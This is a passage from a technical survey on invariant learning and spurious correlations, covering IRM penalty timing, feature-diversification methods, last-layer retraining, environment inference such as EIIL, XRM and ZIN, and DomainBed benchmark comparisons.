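Even if the data determine the invariant features, finding them may take too much computation. The NP-hardness result of Gu and colleagues concerns the worst case, in which the problem can be as hard as possible. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies problems with randomly generated data.

Zhou and colleagues start with a search problem in which the data contain many variables and the label depends on one hidden combination of a few of them. Exhaustive search finds the combination from a moderate number of examples, but they assume that no fast algorithm does. They then create environments by adding one spurious variable, equal to the label times a number that depends on the environment, plus noise. Any fast algorithm that recovered the invariant direction would also solve the original problem. Two environments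 are enough for the argument.

The assumption is motivated by the planted clique problem, a standard conjecture about finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network. Zhou and colleagues say that the assumption does not follow from known results about that problem. The environments also add nothing to the difficulty, since the hidden combination would be just as hard to find without the spurious variable. The theorem therefore shows that invariant learning can be hard because ordinary feature selection is hard, which is weaker than showing that removing spurious features is hard in itself.

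A second result concerns the amount of data. In a Gaussian model with $d$ input dimensions, of which $k$ are invariant, let $\gamma$ measure how much the spurious features' link to the label varies between environments. Below a critical number of examples per environment, no method can reliably recover the invariant features. That number is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2},$$

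where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments. Halving the variation quadruples the data needed, so a few very different environments can be worth more than many similar ones. If there is no variation, no amount of data is enough. The formula assumes that the environments differ in every spurious direction, which takes at least $d - k + 1$ of them. This is the threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues found, one more than the number of spurious dimensions.

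On synthetic data with 20 features (4 of them invariant) and four environments, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method. In a separate test, the share of invariant features correctly identified rose from 20% to 100% as $\gamma$ increased from 0.1 to 0.6, and from 70% to 100% as the number of examples increased from 200 to 2,000.

The evidence from images is weaker. On a version of Coloured MNIST with less label noise than the original, IRM reached 72.0% and ERM 69.0% with 500 training images, and 91.0% and 90.0% with 2,000. On the celebrity photographs of CelebA, IRM's accuracy in the worst group rose from 82% in the setting that Zhou and colleagues call low diversity to 90% in the one they call high diversity. But ERM improved even more, from 76% to 89%, and the spurious cue was also weaker in the high-diversity setting, so the comparison cannot separate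 the effect of diversity from that of the weaker cue. In another test on Coloured MNIST, IRM beat ERM by 7 percentage points in the worst group when the environments did not differ, a gain that this theory does not explain.

Zhou and colleagues recommend measuring diversity before blaming the training method. Their measure is the range, across environments, of each feature's correlation with the label. In the two-cue example, this range is 0 for shape and 0.2 for colour. For images, they apply the measure to the features of a network trained with ERM, so it can miss a stable cue that the network has not learned.

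## Why the penalty's timing matters

A network builds its features during training, so the effect of an invariance penalty depends on when the penalty starts. A strong penalty from the first step can prevent the network from learning anything. If the penalty starts later, the network already relies on colour by then and may have learned little about shape.

### A strong penalty from the first step

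A predictor that always outputs zero has no IRMv1 penalty. Once its outputs begin to correlate with the label, scaling them up would lower the risk, so the derivative of the risk with respect to the outputs' scale is no longer zero and the penalty rises. This happens whether the network is learning shape or colour.

The two-cue example shows how severe this can be. With the predictor $f = w_s s + w_c c$, half the squared error as the loss and a penalty weight of 1,000, training that starts with both weights at zero stops at about 0.001 on shape and almost nothing on colour. The rule $f = 0.5s$ has a lower objective, 0.75 compared with about 1, but gradient descent doesn't reach it because raising shape's weight steadily from 0 to 0.5 would first increase the objective to about 8.6. Shape is given directly as an input here, so even a weight of 0.001 gives the right sign, but an image network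 has to learn a shape feature and would not yet have one if training stopped this early.

The same penalty works if the model is trained with ERM first. ERM gives weights of 0.29 on shape and 0.60 on colour, and training with the penalty from there changes them to 0.54 and 0.10.

Suppose instead that the penalty begins when the network has learned some colour and no shape. With shape held at zero, a colour weight that starts below about 0.36 shrinks almost to zero, while a larger one settles near 0.69. Near 0.69, adding shape lowers both the risk and the penalty, so training can then learn shape. A small change in timing can therefore determine whether the penalty helps or undoes what the network has learned.

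*Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proves related results for a two-layer convolutional network trained with cross-entropy. With a heavy IRMv1 penalty from the start, the network learns neither the stable nor the spurious feature, however many environments there are. If ERM has converged before the penalty is applied, the first step with the penalty strengthens the stable feature and weakens the spurious one. But if ERM has barely learned the stable feature, that step weakens it further. This last result covers only a single step, and in the two-cue example shape can still recover once colour has finished growing.

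### Moving the jump

The usual solution is to train with little or no penalty at first and then raise the penalty weight sharply. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent version of the method, reports that the original IRM code starts with no penalty and, after some iterations, jumps to a high value for the rest of training. It suggests that starting as ERM may matter more than how the weight rises afterwards.

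Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, measured how much the timing matters. They trained on Coloured MNIST with ERM for 0, 50, 100, 150, 200 or 250 epochs (passes through the training data), then switched to one of nine methods, including IRMv1, V-REx, Fish and Fishr. In each case, they tried five penalty weights and used the test environment to choose the weight and stopping point.

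Without ERM pre-training, all nine methods failed at every penalty weight. Pre-training helped, but the best length varied between methods, and too much pre-training could lower test accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. No method reached the 72.1% accuracy of a network trained without the colour cue.

The theory of Chen and colleagues explains why some pre-training helps, but not why too much does harm. A likely reason is that the network memorises the training data, which leaves the penalty close to zero, so a late increase in its weight has little effect.

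### Starting from the correct solution

Zhang and colleagues also started six methods from a network that had learned shape from images without the colour cue. They set each penalty weight to the largest value in their search, which was 1,000 for spectral decoupling and 100,000 for the others. Training still pulled the networks towards colour, and test accuracy fell. So the penalties were too weak to keep the networks using shape, even though the same penalties were too strong for training from a random start.

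The researchers suggest that the constraints may also allow spurious solutions, or that the penalties may be too weak to enforce the constraints. The two-cue example gives little support to either explanation for IRMv1. With shape wrong 25% of the time, no predictor that mixes shape and colour has zero penalty, and a penalty weight of 100,000 would leave colour with a weight of only about 0.001. The comparison is rough because the networks used cross-entropy, but it suggests that the problem comes from many weights and limited data. Such a network can lower the penalty on its training images without becoming invariant on new ones.

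### Building a varied set of features first

Zhang and colleagues propose to give the network many useful features before applying any penalty. Their procedure, which they call Bonsai, has two phases:

1. **Discovery.** Train a network with ERM and sort the training examples into those it classifies correctly and those it gets wrong. Train a new network to minimise the loss in whichever group is worse. Sort the examples again by the new network's errors, add these groups to the old ones and repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
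2. **Synthesis.** Train one final network with a shared representation and a separate linear classifier for each discovery round. Each classifier learns to reproduce the predictions of that round's network, so the representation has to contain the features from all of them.

In the two-cue example, the first network predicts the label from colour. Colour therefore matches the label in every example the network gets right, which is 85% of the data, and in none of the examples it gets wrong. Any use of colour that improves predictions in one group worsens them in the other. Shape matches the label 75% of the time in both groups, so the second network learns shape. Grouping examples by error removes the advantage colour has in both original environments.

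The table shows test accuracy on Coloured MNIST after two discovery rounds, with settings again chosen using the test environment. For the last column, the researchers froze the representation and trained only the classifier.

| Method | Random start | After ERM | After Bonsai | Bonsai, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 54.0% | 68.9% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| V-REx | 53.1% | 69.3% | 70.3% | 69.9% |
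| Fishr | 53.9% | 69.2% | 70.2% | 69.4% |
| Spectral decoupling | 49.8% | 65.5% | 69.8% | 70.4% |
| ERM | 27.3% | 27.3% | 43.4% | 35.6% |

For the first three methods, Bonsai gained at most about one point over well-timed ERM pre-training. Its main advantage is that nobody has to guess the number of pre-training epochs. ERM still did badly on the frozen features, so on this problem the penalty is needed to choose among those features.

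One alternative is to skip the penalty and use the second feature that training finds. Zhang and colleagues tested one such method, Predict then Interpolate, which reached 70.9% on Coloured MNIST but only 51.0% on a version in which shape predicted the label better than colour did. On that version, V-REx with frozen Bonsai features reached 84.0%.

The benefit was larger on the tissue images from five hospitals. With settings chosen on held-out images from the training hospitals, ERM reached 66.6%, and IRMv1 after ERM pre-training reached 68.6%. On frozen Bonsai features, ERM reached 78.2% and IRMv1 reached 78.0%. ERM's standard deviation across five runs also fell from 9.8 to 2.6 points. The gain came from the Bonsai features, and adding the invariance penalty did not increase it. A third discovery round lowered accuracy to about 73%, because it found weaker features that had to fit into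 the same representation.

### Balancing several objectives

*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) keeps the ERM phase but replaces the jump with penalty weights that change at every step. It treats training loss and invariance as separate objectives. A predictor is Pareto optimal if no other predictor is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Minimising a weighted sum of the objectives with fixed weights finds some Pareto optimal predictors but can miss others, whatever the weights are.

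No weighting of the objectives helps if the wrong predictor scores better on them. For example, when shape is wrong only 10% of the time, a predictor based on shape alone is not Pareto optimal, because the mixed predictor of Kamath and colleagues also has zero penalty but a lower training risk. The researchers therefore add the V-REx penalty as a third objective.

The two-cue example shows why this works. If colour has any weight, a zero IRMv1 penalty requires $w_s = 1/(2a)$, where $a$ is shape's correlation with the label, while equal risks require $w_s = 1/a$. Since $w_s$ cannot equal both, satisfying both conditions requires colour's weight to be zero.

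PAIR first trains with ERM. It then uses an existing solver to set the weights of the three objectives at each step, aiming for a chosen ratio between them. In most experiments, the target was an IRMv1 penalty ten billion times smaller than the training loss and a V-REx penalty a trillion times smaller. Targets this extreme amount to reducing both penalties as far as possible while the solver tracks the training loss.

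| Method | Coloured MNIST | Shape wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1% | 73.3% |
| IRMv1 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| V-REx | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Both penalties, fixed weights | 65.8% | 81.6% |
| PAIR | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Network trained without the colour cue | 72.2% | 86.5% |

PAIR clearly beat IRMv1 on the second problem, but V-REx alone came within one point of PAIR on both problems, a gap of about one standard deviation. The adaptive weights worked better than fixed weights on the same penalties. On six real data sets, PAIR had the best average rank of nine methods. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, its worst-group accuracy was 75.2%, compared with 66.3% for IRMv1 and 56.0% for ERM. On camera-trap images, however, its F1 score was 27.9, below ERM's 30.8.

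Chen and colleagues also used the balance between objectives to choose among trained models. On DomainBed's Coloured MNIST, this raised IRMv1's accuracy in the reversed environment from 9.9% to 24.2%, still far below chance.

### Keeping old features while learning new ones

FeAT, the method that accompanies the proofs about the two-layer network, builds varied features in a single network. After each round, the program sorts the training examples by whether the network classified them correctly. It then trains a new classifier and the shared representation to minimise

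$$\max_i\, R_{A_i}(w_k \circ \Phi) + \lambda \sum_i R_{K_i}(w_i \circ \Phi).$$

The sets $A_i$ contain the whole training set and the examples misclassified in earlier rounds. Lowering the worst risk among them pushes the network to learn something new. The sets $K_i$ contain the examples classified correctly in each earlier round. Each old classifier $w_i$ must still work on its own set with the current representation $\Phi$, which helps the network keep what it has learned. Bonsai trains a new network in every round and combines them afterwards, so it can lose features in the final step. Chen and colleagues' experiments used a lighter version of FeAT that stores only the latest sets and classifier.

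On Coloured MNIST, training accuracy after the first round was 85.1%, almost exactly what colour alone gives, and test accuracy was 11.1%. After the second round, they were 71.9% and 70.6%. After the third, test accuracy fell to 10.1%. The program can detect the drop without test data, because accuracy on the examples it is supposed to retain also fell, from 88.1% to 43.8%.

The researchers then froze the features and trained a classifier with IRMv1. Test accuracy was 59.8% with ERM features, 70.3% with Bonsai and 70.6% with FeAT. Accuracy was already 70.6% after FeAT's second round, so on this data set the rounds had already found the stable cue and IRMv1 mainly preserved it. When shape was wrong only 10% of the time, FeAT had a clearer advantage, with 82.3% against 76.7% for Bonsai and 73.8% for ERM. On six real data sets, replacing ERM features with FeAT features changed IRMv1's score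 by between −0.1 and +2.3 points.

### Retraining only the last layer

Bonsai and FeAT assume that ERM learns too few features. A rival explanation is that ERM learns the stable features well enough, but the last layer gives them too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by training a network on Waterbirds images in which the background matched the bird 95% of the time. Its accuracy in the worst group was 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% when the background was replaced with plain grey. When the background matched the bird in every training image, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. The network could recognise the birds, but the background often had more influence on its predictions.

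Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, replaces the last layer with one fitted on a small data set with equal numbers of examples of each combination of label and spurious cue. In the two-cue example, colour would predict the label correctly half the time in such a set, and the best weights would be 0.5 on shape and 0 on colour.

| Data set | ERM, worst group | Retrained last layer | Group DRO |
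|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

The task in MultiNLI is to classify how two sentences are related, and words such as "never" are the spurious cue. Group DRO minimises the loss in the worst group and requires a group label for every training example. Retraining the last layer requires group labels only for the small balanced set. That is still more than IRM requires, because someone must know what the spurious cue is and record it for each example in that set.

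The balanced set should also consist of examples the network hasn't trained on. When Kirichenko and colleagues took it from the training data, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was only 58.0%. The network's features probably look more reliable than they are if it has already fitted the examples.

### Adjusting each environment's features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, who also showed that IRM can need more environments than there are spurious dimensions, came to a similar view of the last layer in *Domain-Adjusted Regression* (2022). They trained networks with ERM, froze the features and fitted a new last layer on labelled data that included the test environment. They call this cheating because such data are normally unavailable. Refitting the last layer this way raised accuracy by about 10 to 15 points over the best existing methods. Training the whole network with the same extra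 data was rarely much better, although it was about five points better in a few environments.

Domain-adjusted regression (DARE) needs no labels from the test environment. It rescales and rotates the frozen features in each training environment so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1. It then fits one linear classifier, which must give every class equal probability at each environment's average feature value. For a new environment, it uses the average of the training adjustments or computes an adjustment from unlabelled test inputs.

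On Office-Home, which contains images of everyday objects in four styles, DARE was about three points more accurate than ERM in each style. In one of the four VLCS collections, it was 3.6 points less accurate. The method's guarantee covers environments that differ mainly in ways the training environments already do. DARE would not solve the two-cue example. Both cues already have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation changes only from 0.3 to 0.4, so the adjustment would barely change the features and the classifier would still follow colour.

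IRM also did better on frozen features than it had when training whole networks. On DomainNet, a large collection of photographs and drawings, it beat ERM in five of six test environments. Invariance may not be the reason, however, because ERM did about as well when Rosenfeld and colleagues gave less weight to the larger environments.

### When the network never learned the stable feature

A new last layer cannot use information that the representation lacks. Kirichenko and colleagues tested new last layers on images with digits above photographs of cars and trucks. Shah and colleagues had found that networks trained on similar images used only the digits. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a new last layer could identify the vehicle almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone. When the digit always matched, the new last layer did about as well as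 one fitted to a network trained only on digits, which reached 61.4% accuracy. Chance is 50%, so the network trained on the combined images had learned little about vehicles.

A network can learn the stable feature from a few training examples that break the spurious correlation, even if it hardly uses that feature in its predictions. On a five-colour version of Coloured MNIST without label noise, where colour matched the label 99.5% of the time, training a new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 80.4%.

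Pre-training matters too. The networks in the Waterbirds experiments were pre-trained on ImageNet. Without pre-training, the 4,800 Waterbirds training images were too few, and a new last layer reached only 53.9% accuracy in the worst group. On the much larger CelebA, it reached 85.0% without pre-training. Further training on the task also helped, since a last layer fitted to ImageNet features alone reached 88.7% on Waterbirds and 73.1% on CelebA, below the best results.

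Retraining only the last layer partly corrects a network's bias towards texture. Doing this on ImageNet pictures with their original texture removed raised shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those pictures gave 81.4%. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that a new last layer can improve results for the worst-performing group in medical images but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

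The tissue images show how both explanations can be partly right. Zhang and colleagues judged the ERM features too poor because IRMv1 reached 69.6% on frozen ERM features, compared with 78.0% on Bonsai features. But when Chen and colleagues fitted the last layer with labelled images from the test hospital, accuracy was 95.1% with ERM features, 95.2% with Bonsai and 95.3% with FeAT. The ERM features therefore contained the information needed for the test hospital. The training hospitals' data did not provide a way to find the right weights for those features, but a more varied representation made the search easier.

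## Where the environments come from

An invariance penalty needs data that someone has already divided into environments. Some data divides naturally by hospital or camera location, but many data sets, such as the small photographs of CIFAR-10, have no natural division. Several methods therefore try to infer environments, either from a trained network's mistakes or from extra information recorded with each example.

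### What a useful split does

A useful split changes the spurious feature's link to the label and leaves the stable feature's link alone. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, write these two requirements in terms of entropy. Let $H(Y \mid X)$ be the uncertainty about the label that remains once a feature $X$ is known, and let $E$ be the environment. For the stable features $X_v$, the environment must add nothing:

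$$H(Y \mid X_v, E) = H(Y \mid X_v).$$

For each spurious feature $X_s$, at least one available split must add something:

$$H(Y \mid X_s) - H(Y \mid X_s, E) > 0.$$

The table shows how many bits of information the environment adds about the label once one cue is known, using the pooled data of the two-cue example. A useful split meets both requirements, with a positive number for colour and zero for shape.

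| How the data are split | Added once colour is known | Added once shape is known |
|---|---|---|
| The two original environments | 0.014 | 0 |
| At random | 0 | 0 |
| By label | 0.610 | 0.811 |
| By whether colour matches the label | 0.610 | 0 |
| By whether shape matches the label | 0 | 0.811 |

After a random split, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in both halves, so an invariance penalty has no difference between them to reduce. If the data are split by label instead, the examples with $s = +1$ all have label $+1$ in one environment and $-1$ in the other. Shape then looks completely unstable, and no function of shape and colour satisfies the invariance condition.

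The best split in the table separates the examples in which colour matches the label from those in which it doesn't. Colour's correlation with the label becomes $+1$ in one environment and $-1$ in the other, while shape's stays at 0.5 in both. The IRMv1 penalty on the colour rule $0.7c$ rises from 0.0098 in the original environments to 1.46. But making this split requires knowing which cue is spurious, or having a model that relies on it.

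### Inferring environments from a reference model

ERM often produces such a model. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use it in a method called EIIL:

1. Train a reference model $\tilde\Phi$ with ERM and freeze it.
2. Give each example $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$. Adjust these probabilities to make the reference model's invariance penalty as large as possible:

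$$\max_q \sum_{e} \Big\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\, \ell\big(w \cdot \tilde\Phi(x_i), y_i\big) \Big\rVert.$$

3. Draw an environment for each example from these probabilities, and train a new model on the result with IRMv1 or group DRO.

On Coloured MNIST, EIIL reached 68.4% test accuracy without using the original environments, compared with 65.5% for IRM, which used them, and 13.8% for ERM. Its lead over IRM is about the size of the variation between runs, but EIIL clearly did not need the original environments. On Waterbirds, where the last step used group DRO, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with the true groups.

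The search can also settle on a bad split. Creager and colleagues describe a faster version that groups examples with similar reference outputs and then divides each group between two environments. They note that this objective has several optima, including one that puts all the examples with the same label together. The full penalty does not favour that split in the two-cue example, because for the reference rule $0.7c$ it is 1.46 when the split follows colour's agreement with the label and zero when the split follows the label. Lin and colleagues still count EIIL among the methods that break their first requirement, because a method that can place every example freely could choose a split that makes the stable feature look unstable. EIIL's result on Coloured MNIST shows that this need not happen.

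A more practical danger is that the reference model learns shape. The inferred environments then differ in how shape relates to the label, as in the last row of the table, so the invariance penalty removes shape and keeps colour. Creager and colleagues produced this failure by changing how often shape disagrees with the label in Coloured MNIST. With more than 20% disagreement, EIIL matched or beat IRM. Between 10% and 20%, it was worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, where the reference model learned shape, EIIL failed and ERM did well. With a hand-coded colour classifier as the reference, EIIL worked at every level of disagreement.

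### More than one spurious cue

Even if a reference model has learned only spurious cues, the environments built from it may reveal just one of them. Suppose each image in the two-cue example also has a patch that matches the label 80% of the time, independently of colour given the label. If we split the data by whether colour matches the label, the patch has a correlation of 0.6 with the label in both environments. It looks as stable as shape and predicts the label better, so an invariance method would keep it.

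*When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) proves that splits like EIIL's fail in this way when there are two spurious cues of unequal strength. It also shows that the environments need the same proportions of labels. On the MultiNLI sentence pairs, EIIL inferred two environments with 2.87 and 0.17 examples of one label for each example of the other.

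Their own method divides the examples by the reference model's output. It keeps splitting each group at the median until the outputs for the two labels differ little within it, so that the spurious prediction carries little information about the label there. It then reweights the examples to give every group the same mix of labels. In the two-cue example with a colour-based reference, the groups are the two colours. Before reweighting, the expected label given $s = +1$ is 0.89 in one group and −0.31 in the other, which would make shape look unstable. After reweighting, it is 0.5 in both.

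On a version of Coloured MNIST with a coloured digit and a patch, this method reached 62.5% with IRM, compared with 50.6% for both ERM and EIIL with IRM. The researchers chose the settings for these runs on validation data that resembled the training data. When they used the test distribution to choose settings, the gap narrowed to 67.5% against 63.6%. On HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which shared words are a misleading cue, this method scored 69.1%, EIIL 65.4% and ERM 64.9%.

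### Stopping while the network still relies on the easy cue

A fully trained network may make too few mistakes to reveal its shortcut, because it has memorised the exceptions. Creager and colleagues found that partly trained reference models gave better environments on Waterbirds. They suspect that the network relies most on the background early in training.

Other methods use the same effect. Just Train Twice trains a first network for a limited number of epochs, then gives more weight to the examples that network got wrong. Learning from Failure trains the first network with a modified cross-entropy loss. This loss multiplies each example's gradient by a power of the probability the network already gives the correct label, so examples that fit the easy cue count for more.

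It is hard to know when to stop training the first network. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier methods reached 79% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds if the first network stopped at exactly the right time, and 68% if it trained on. Finding the right time usually requires a validation set with annotated environments. Just Train Twice's worst-group accuracy, averaged over four data sets, was 76.2% with such annotations and 58.9% without them. Someone with a small annotated set could instead use it to retrain the last layer directly, as Kirichenko and colleagues did.

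### Twin networks

Cross-risk minimisation (XRM), the method of Pezeshki and colleagues, makes the networks rely more on the easy cue as training goes on, so it does not need to stop early:

1. Divide the training data at random into two halves and train one network on each. Every example is then new to one of the twins.
2. At each step, compare every example's current label with the prediction of the twin that does not train on it. If the two differ, replace the label with the prediction, with a probability that grows with that twin's confidence. For two classes and a predicted probability $p$, this is $2p - 1$.
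3. Repeat this for several training settings and keep the pair of twins with the most changed labels at the end.
4. Put an example in one environment if both twins predict its original label, and in the other if at least one of them gets it wrong.

In the two-cue example, a twin that has learned only colour gives probability 0.85 to the label that colour suggests. When colour is wrong, the example's label therefore changes with probability 0.7 at the next step. The changed labels agree with colour, which makes both twins more confident in colour and leads to further changes. Eventually, the twins predict colour almost perfectly, and the examples they get wrong under the original labels are those where colour disagrees with the label.

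Pezeshki and colleagues then trained with group DRO, using each combination of label and environment as a group. The table shows worst-group test accuracy. In the first column of results, the groups are just the classes.

| Data set | No environments | Human annotations | XRM environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 86.5% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 68.4% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI | 68.6% | 73.4% | 72.1% |
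| CivilComments | 66.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Coloured MNIST | 9.9% | 10.1% | 69.7% |

On the first four data sets, XRM's average is almost the same as the average with human annotations. A rival method, BAM, also uses no annotations and came within a point of XRM's average. In the last row, group DRO fails with the original environments because colour is a better cue than shape in both. XRM puts the images with the wrong colour in a separate environment, where colour fails completely.

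XRM did less well on DomainNet, a large collection of photographs and drawings. CORAL, which matches feature covariances across environments, averaged 35.9% there with XRM's environments and 42.0% with the original ones, compared with 31.7% for ERM. XRM's split of CIFAR-10 showed which cues a network uses. The aeroplanes that the twins recognised were mostly against blue sky, and the ones they missed had less typical backgrounds.

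### The same pooled data, two different answers

All these methods assume that the cue a network learns first or relies on most is the spurious one. Pezeshki and colleagues tested XRM on four versions of Coloured MNIST. In two of them, colour was the stable cue and the link between shape and label reversed at test.

| Stable cue | Shape matches the label in training | Colour matches the label in training | ERM, test | XRM with group DRO, test |
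|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% |
| Shape | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% |
| Colour | 85% | 75% | 75% | 40% |
| Colour | 75% | 85% | 85% | 57% |

XRM worked whenever shape was stable, even when shape was the more accurate cue, and failed whenever colour was stable. This happened because the networks learn colour faster than shape.

The first and last rows have the same pooled training data. Lin and colleagues use this pair to show that no method can succeed on both. The first case is the two-cue example. In the second, colour always matches the label 85% of the time, while shape matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. Once pooled, both cases have the same proportions:

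| Cues that match the label | Share of pooled data |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 63.75% |
| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

A method given only these data has no basis for choosing shape in one case and colour in the other. Lin and colleagues prove that for any pooled distribution that includes spurious features, another process with different stable features could have produced the same distribution.

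The experiments are consistent with the theorem. EIIL scored 67.2% when shape was the stable feature and 17.8% when colour was. IRM, which was given the true environments, scored 66.4% and 84.7% in the same two cases. Inferring environments from pooled data can still be useful, because the easy cue is often the unreliable one. But the success of EIIL or XRM on Waterbirds depends on that assumption, which the pooled training data cannot confirm.

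### Using side information

Lin and colleagues instead divide the data using side information $Z$, such as the time or place at which someone recorded an example. Their method, ZIN, learns a function $\rho$ that turns $Z$ into weights for $K$ environments. With $R_k$ as the risk in environment $k$ under these weights, it solves

$$\min_{w,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\, w_1, \dots, w_K}\ R(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big[ R_k(w \circ \Phi) - R_k(w_k \circ \Phi) \Big].$$

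The bracket measures how much a separate classifier would improve the fit to environment $k$. Training looks for the split that maximizes these gains, and for features that keep them small under that split. Wang and colleagues later added their learned penalty weight to this kind of search.

If features are selected from a list, and under further assumptions about the model and the data, ZIN finds the stable ones if and only if the two entropy requirements hold. The first must hold for every split that $Z$ allows. This rules out side information that is a direct cause or effect of the label, since it would still help predict the label once the stable features are known. The user can't check this requirement directly without knowing the stable features, so they have to argue for it from what they know about the data.

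In one simulation, the stable feature matched the label in 90% of cases. The spurious feature matched it in 99.9% of cases in the first half of the period and 70% in the second. With time as side information, ZIN reached 85.4% accuracy in the worst test environment, compared with 85.5% for IRM with the true split, 57.3% for ERM and 16.8% for EIIL.

On real data, the choice of side information made a large difference. When the task was to recognise smiles in CelebA, with gender as the spurious cue, ZIN's worst-case accuracy was 47.6% with one recorded attribute, no better than ERM. It rose to 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven, while IRM with environments based on gender reached 75.0%. On Landcover, a satellite data set, ZIN scored 66.1% on a new continent when given location and 62.5% when given climate. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to climate being directly informative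 about land cover, which breaks the first requirement.

### Learning which changes to make

Another option is to create new environments by altering the training examples. In *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025) define a family of transformations with a setting $\gamma$, such as an angle of rotation or the strength of the link between colour and label. Their method learns a probability distribution over $\gamma$ together with the model. The objective is the average risk over the transformed data, plus an invariance penalty and a term that keeps the learned distribution close to a fixed starting one.

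With the IRM penalty, the method reached 72.3% on Coloured MNIST, compared with 66.8% for standard IRM. On rotated digits, worst-case accuracy rose from 65.8% to 94.2%, but standard IRM had trained on only two angles, while the new method could use all five. With group DRO, the method reached 87.8% in the worst group on Waterbirds, compared with 86.0% for ordinary group DRO.

The Coloured MNIST result depends heavily on the choice of transformation. The learned distribution centred on environments in which colour disagrees with the label about 35% of the time. Predicting the label from colour is right only 65% of the time in those environments, compared with 75% for shape, so colour is no longer the better cue even in training. IRM did equally well, at 72.2%, when the researchers gave it environments with disagreement rates of 20% and 80%. Matymov and colleagues acknowledge that the user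 must still specify the family of transformations. A user who chooses to vary colour has already supplied the information that Lin and colleagues' theorem shows is missing from the pooled data.

### Prompts as environments for language models

A language model trains on text from many sources, usually without a division into environments. Gupta and colleagues proposed in 2024, in a paper called *Context is Environment*, that the context of an input can play that role. In December 2026, Lopez-Paz, a co-author of that paper, applied the idea to the context in which someone asks a question, such as a persona, a discipline or a language. He sketches a test that needs no retraining:

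1. Ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant factors could change the answer to a question.
2. Ask the question again under each of these framings.
3. Give the model all the answers and ask what stays the same across them.
4. If the answers have no common core, decline to answer. Otherwise, the user may also train the model further on the question and the common answer.

For a list of symptoms, the framings could be the perspectives of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. The self-consistency technique repeats the same prompt many times and takes a majority vote, whereas Lopez-Paz's procedure changes the prompt and tests whether the answers still agree.

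He also explains why the idea might work better here than it did for image classifiers. A classifier outputs only a label, which reveals little about the cue it used. A language model can write that it thinks the bird is a waterbird because there is water in the background, which exposes the shortcut. This helps only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

Lopez-Paz proposes this procedure but reports no experiments with it. The model has to generate framings that matter, and if there are too many, the answer common to all of them may be empty. The framings also all draw on one model and its training text. If that text repeats an error throughout, the error can appear in the answers under every framing, just as colour keeps the same correlation with the label in two random halves of a data set. Lopez-Paz says catching such errors requires environments from elsewhere,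 such as different models, retrieved documents or experiments in the world.

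## How invariance objectives compare with ordinary training

Coloured MNIST was built so that ordinary training (ERM) would fail, and IRM raised test accuracy on it from 17.1% to 66.9%. IRM is also often far more accurate than ERM on other data with a deliberately reversed shortcut, including text. On photographs and other data that nobody altered, well-tuned ERM usually does about as well as IRM or better.

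### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalisation, which means learning from several environments to predict in a new one. The results were hard to compare because the studies used different networks, data preparation and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed to test the methods under the same conditions.

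The first version compared nine methods on seven image data sets: a coloured version of MNIST, a version of MNIST rotated by six different angles, PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet. The researchers tested on each environment in turn, after training the networks on the rest. They tried 20 random settings of each method per test environment and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

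With settings chosen on held-out images from the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0% across the seven data sets. The best method, CORAL, averaged 67.2%. IRM averaged 66.0%, and most of its gap with ERM came from DomainNet, where it scored 35.7% against ERM's 41.2%.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared ERM with the best published results on four data sets, and ERM did better on all four. On PACS, for example, it reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the previous best method. They suspect that the gains came from a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images. They add that their results do not refute the earlier work, since other methods might improve with the same techniques.

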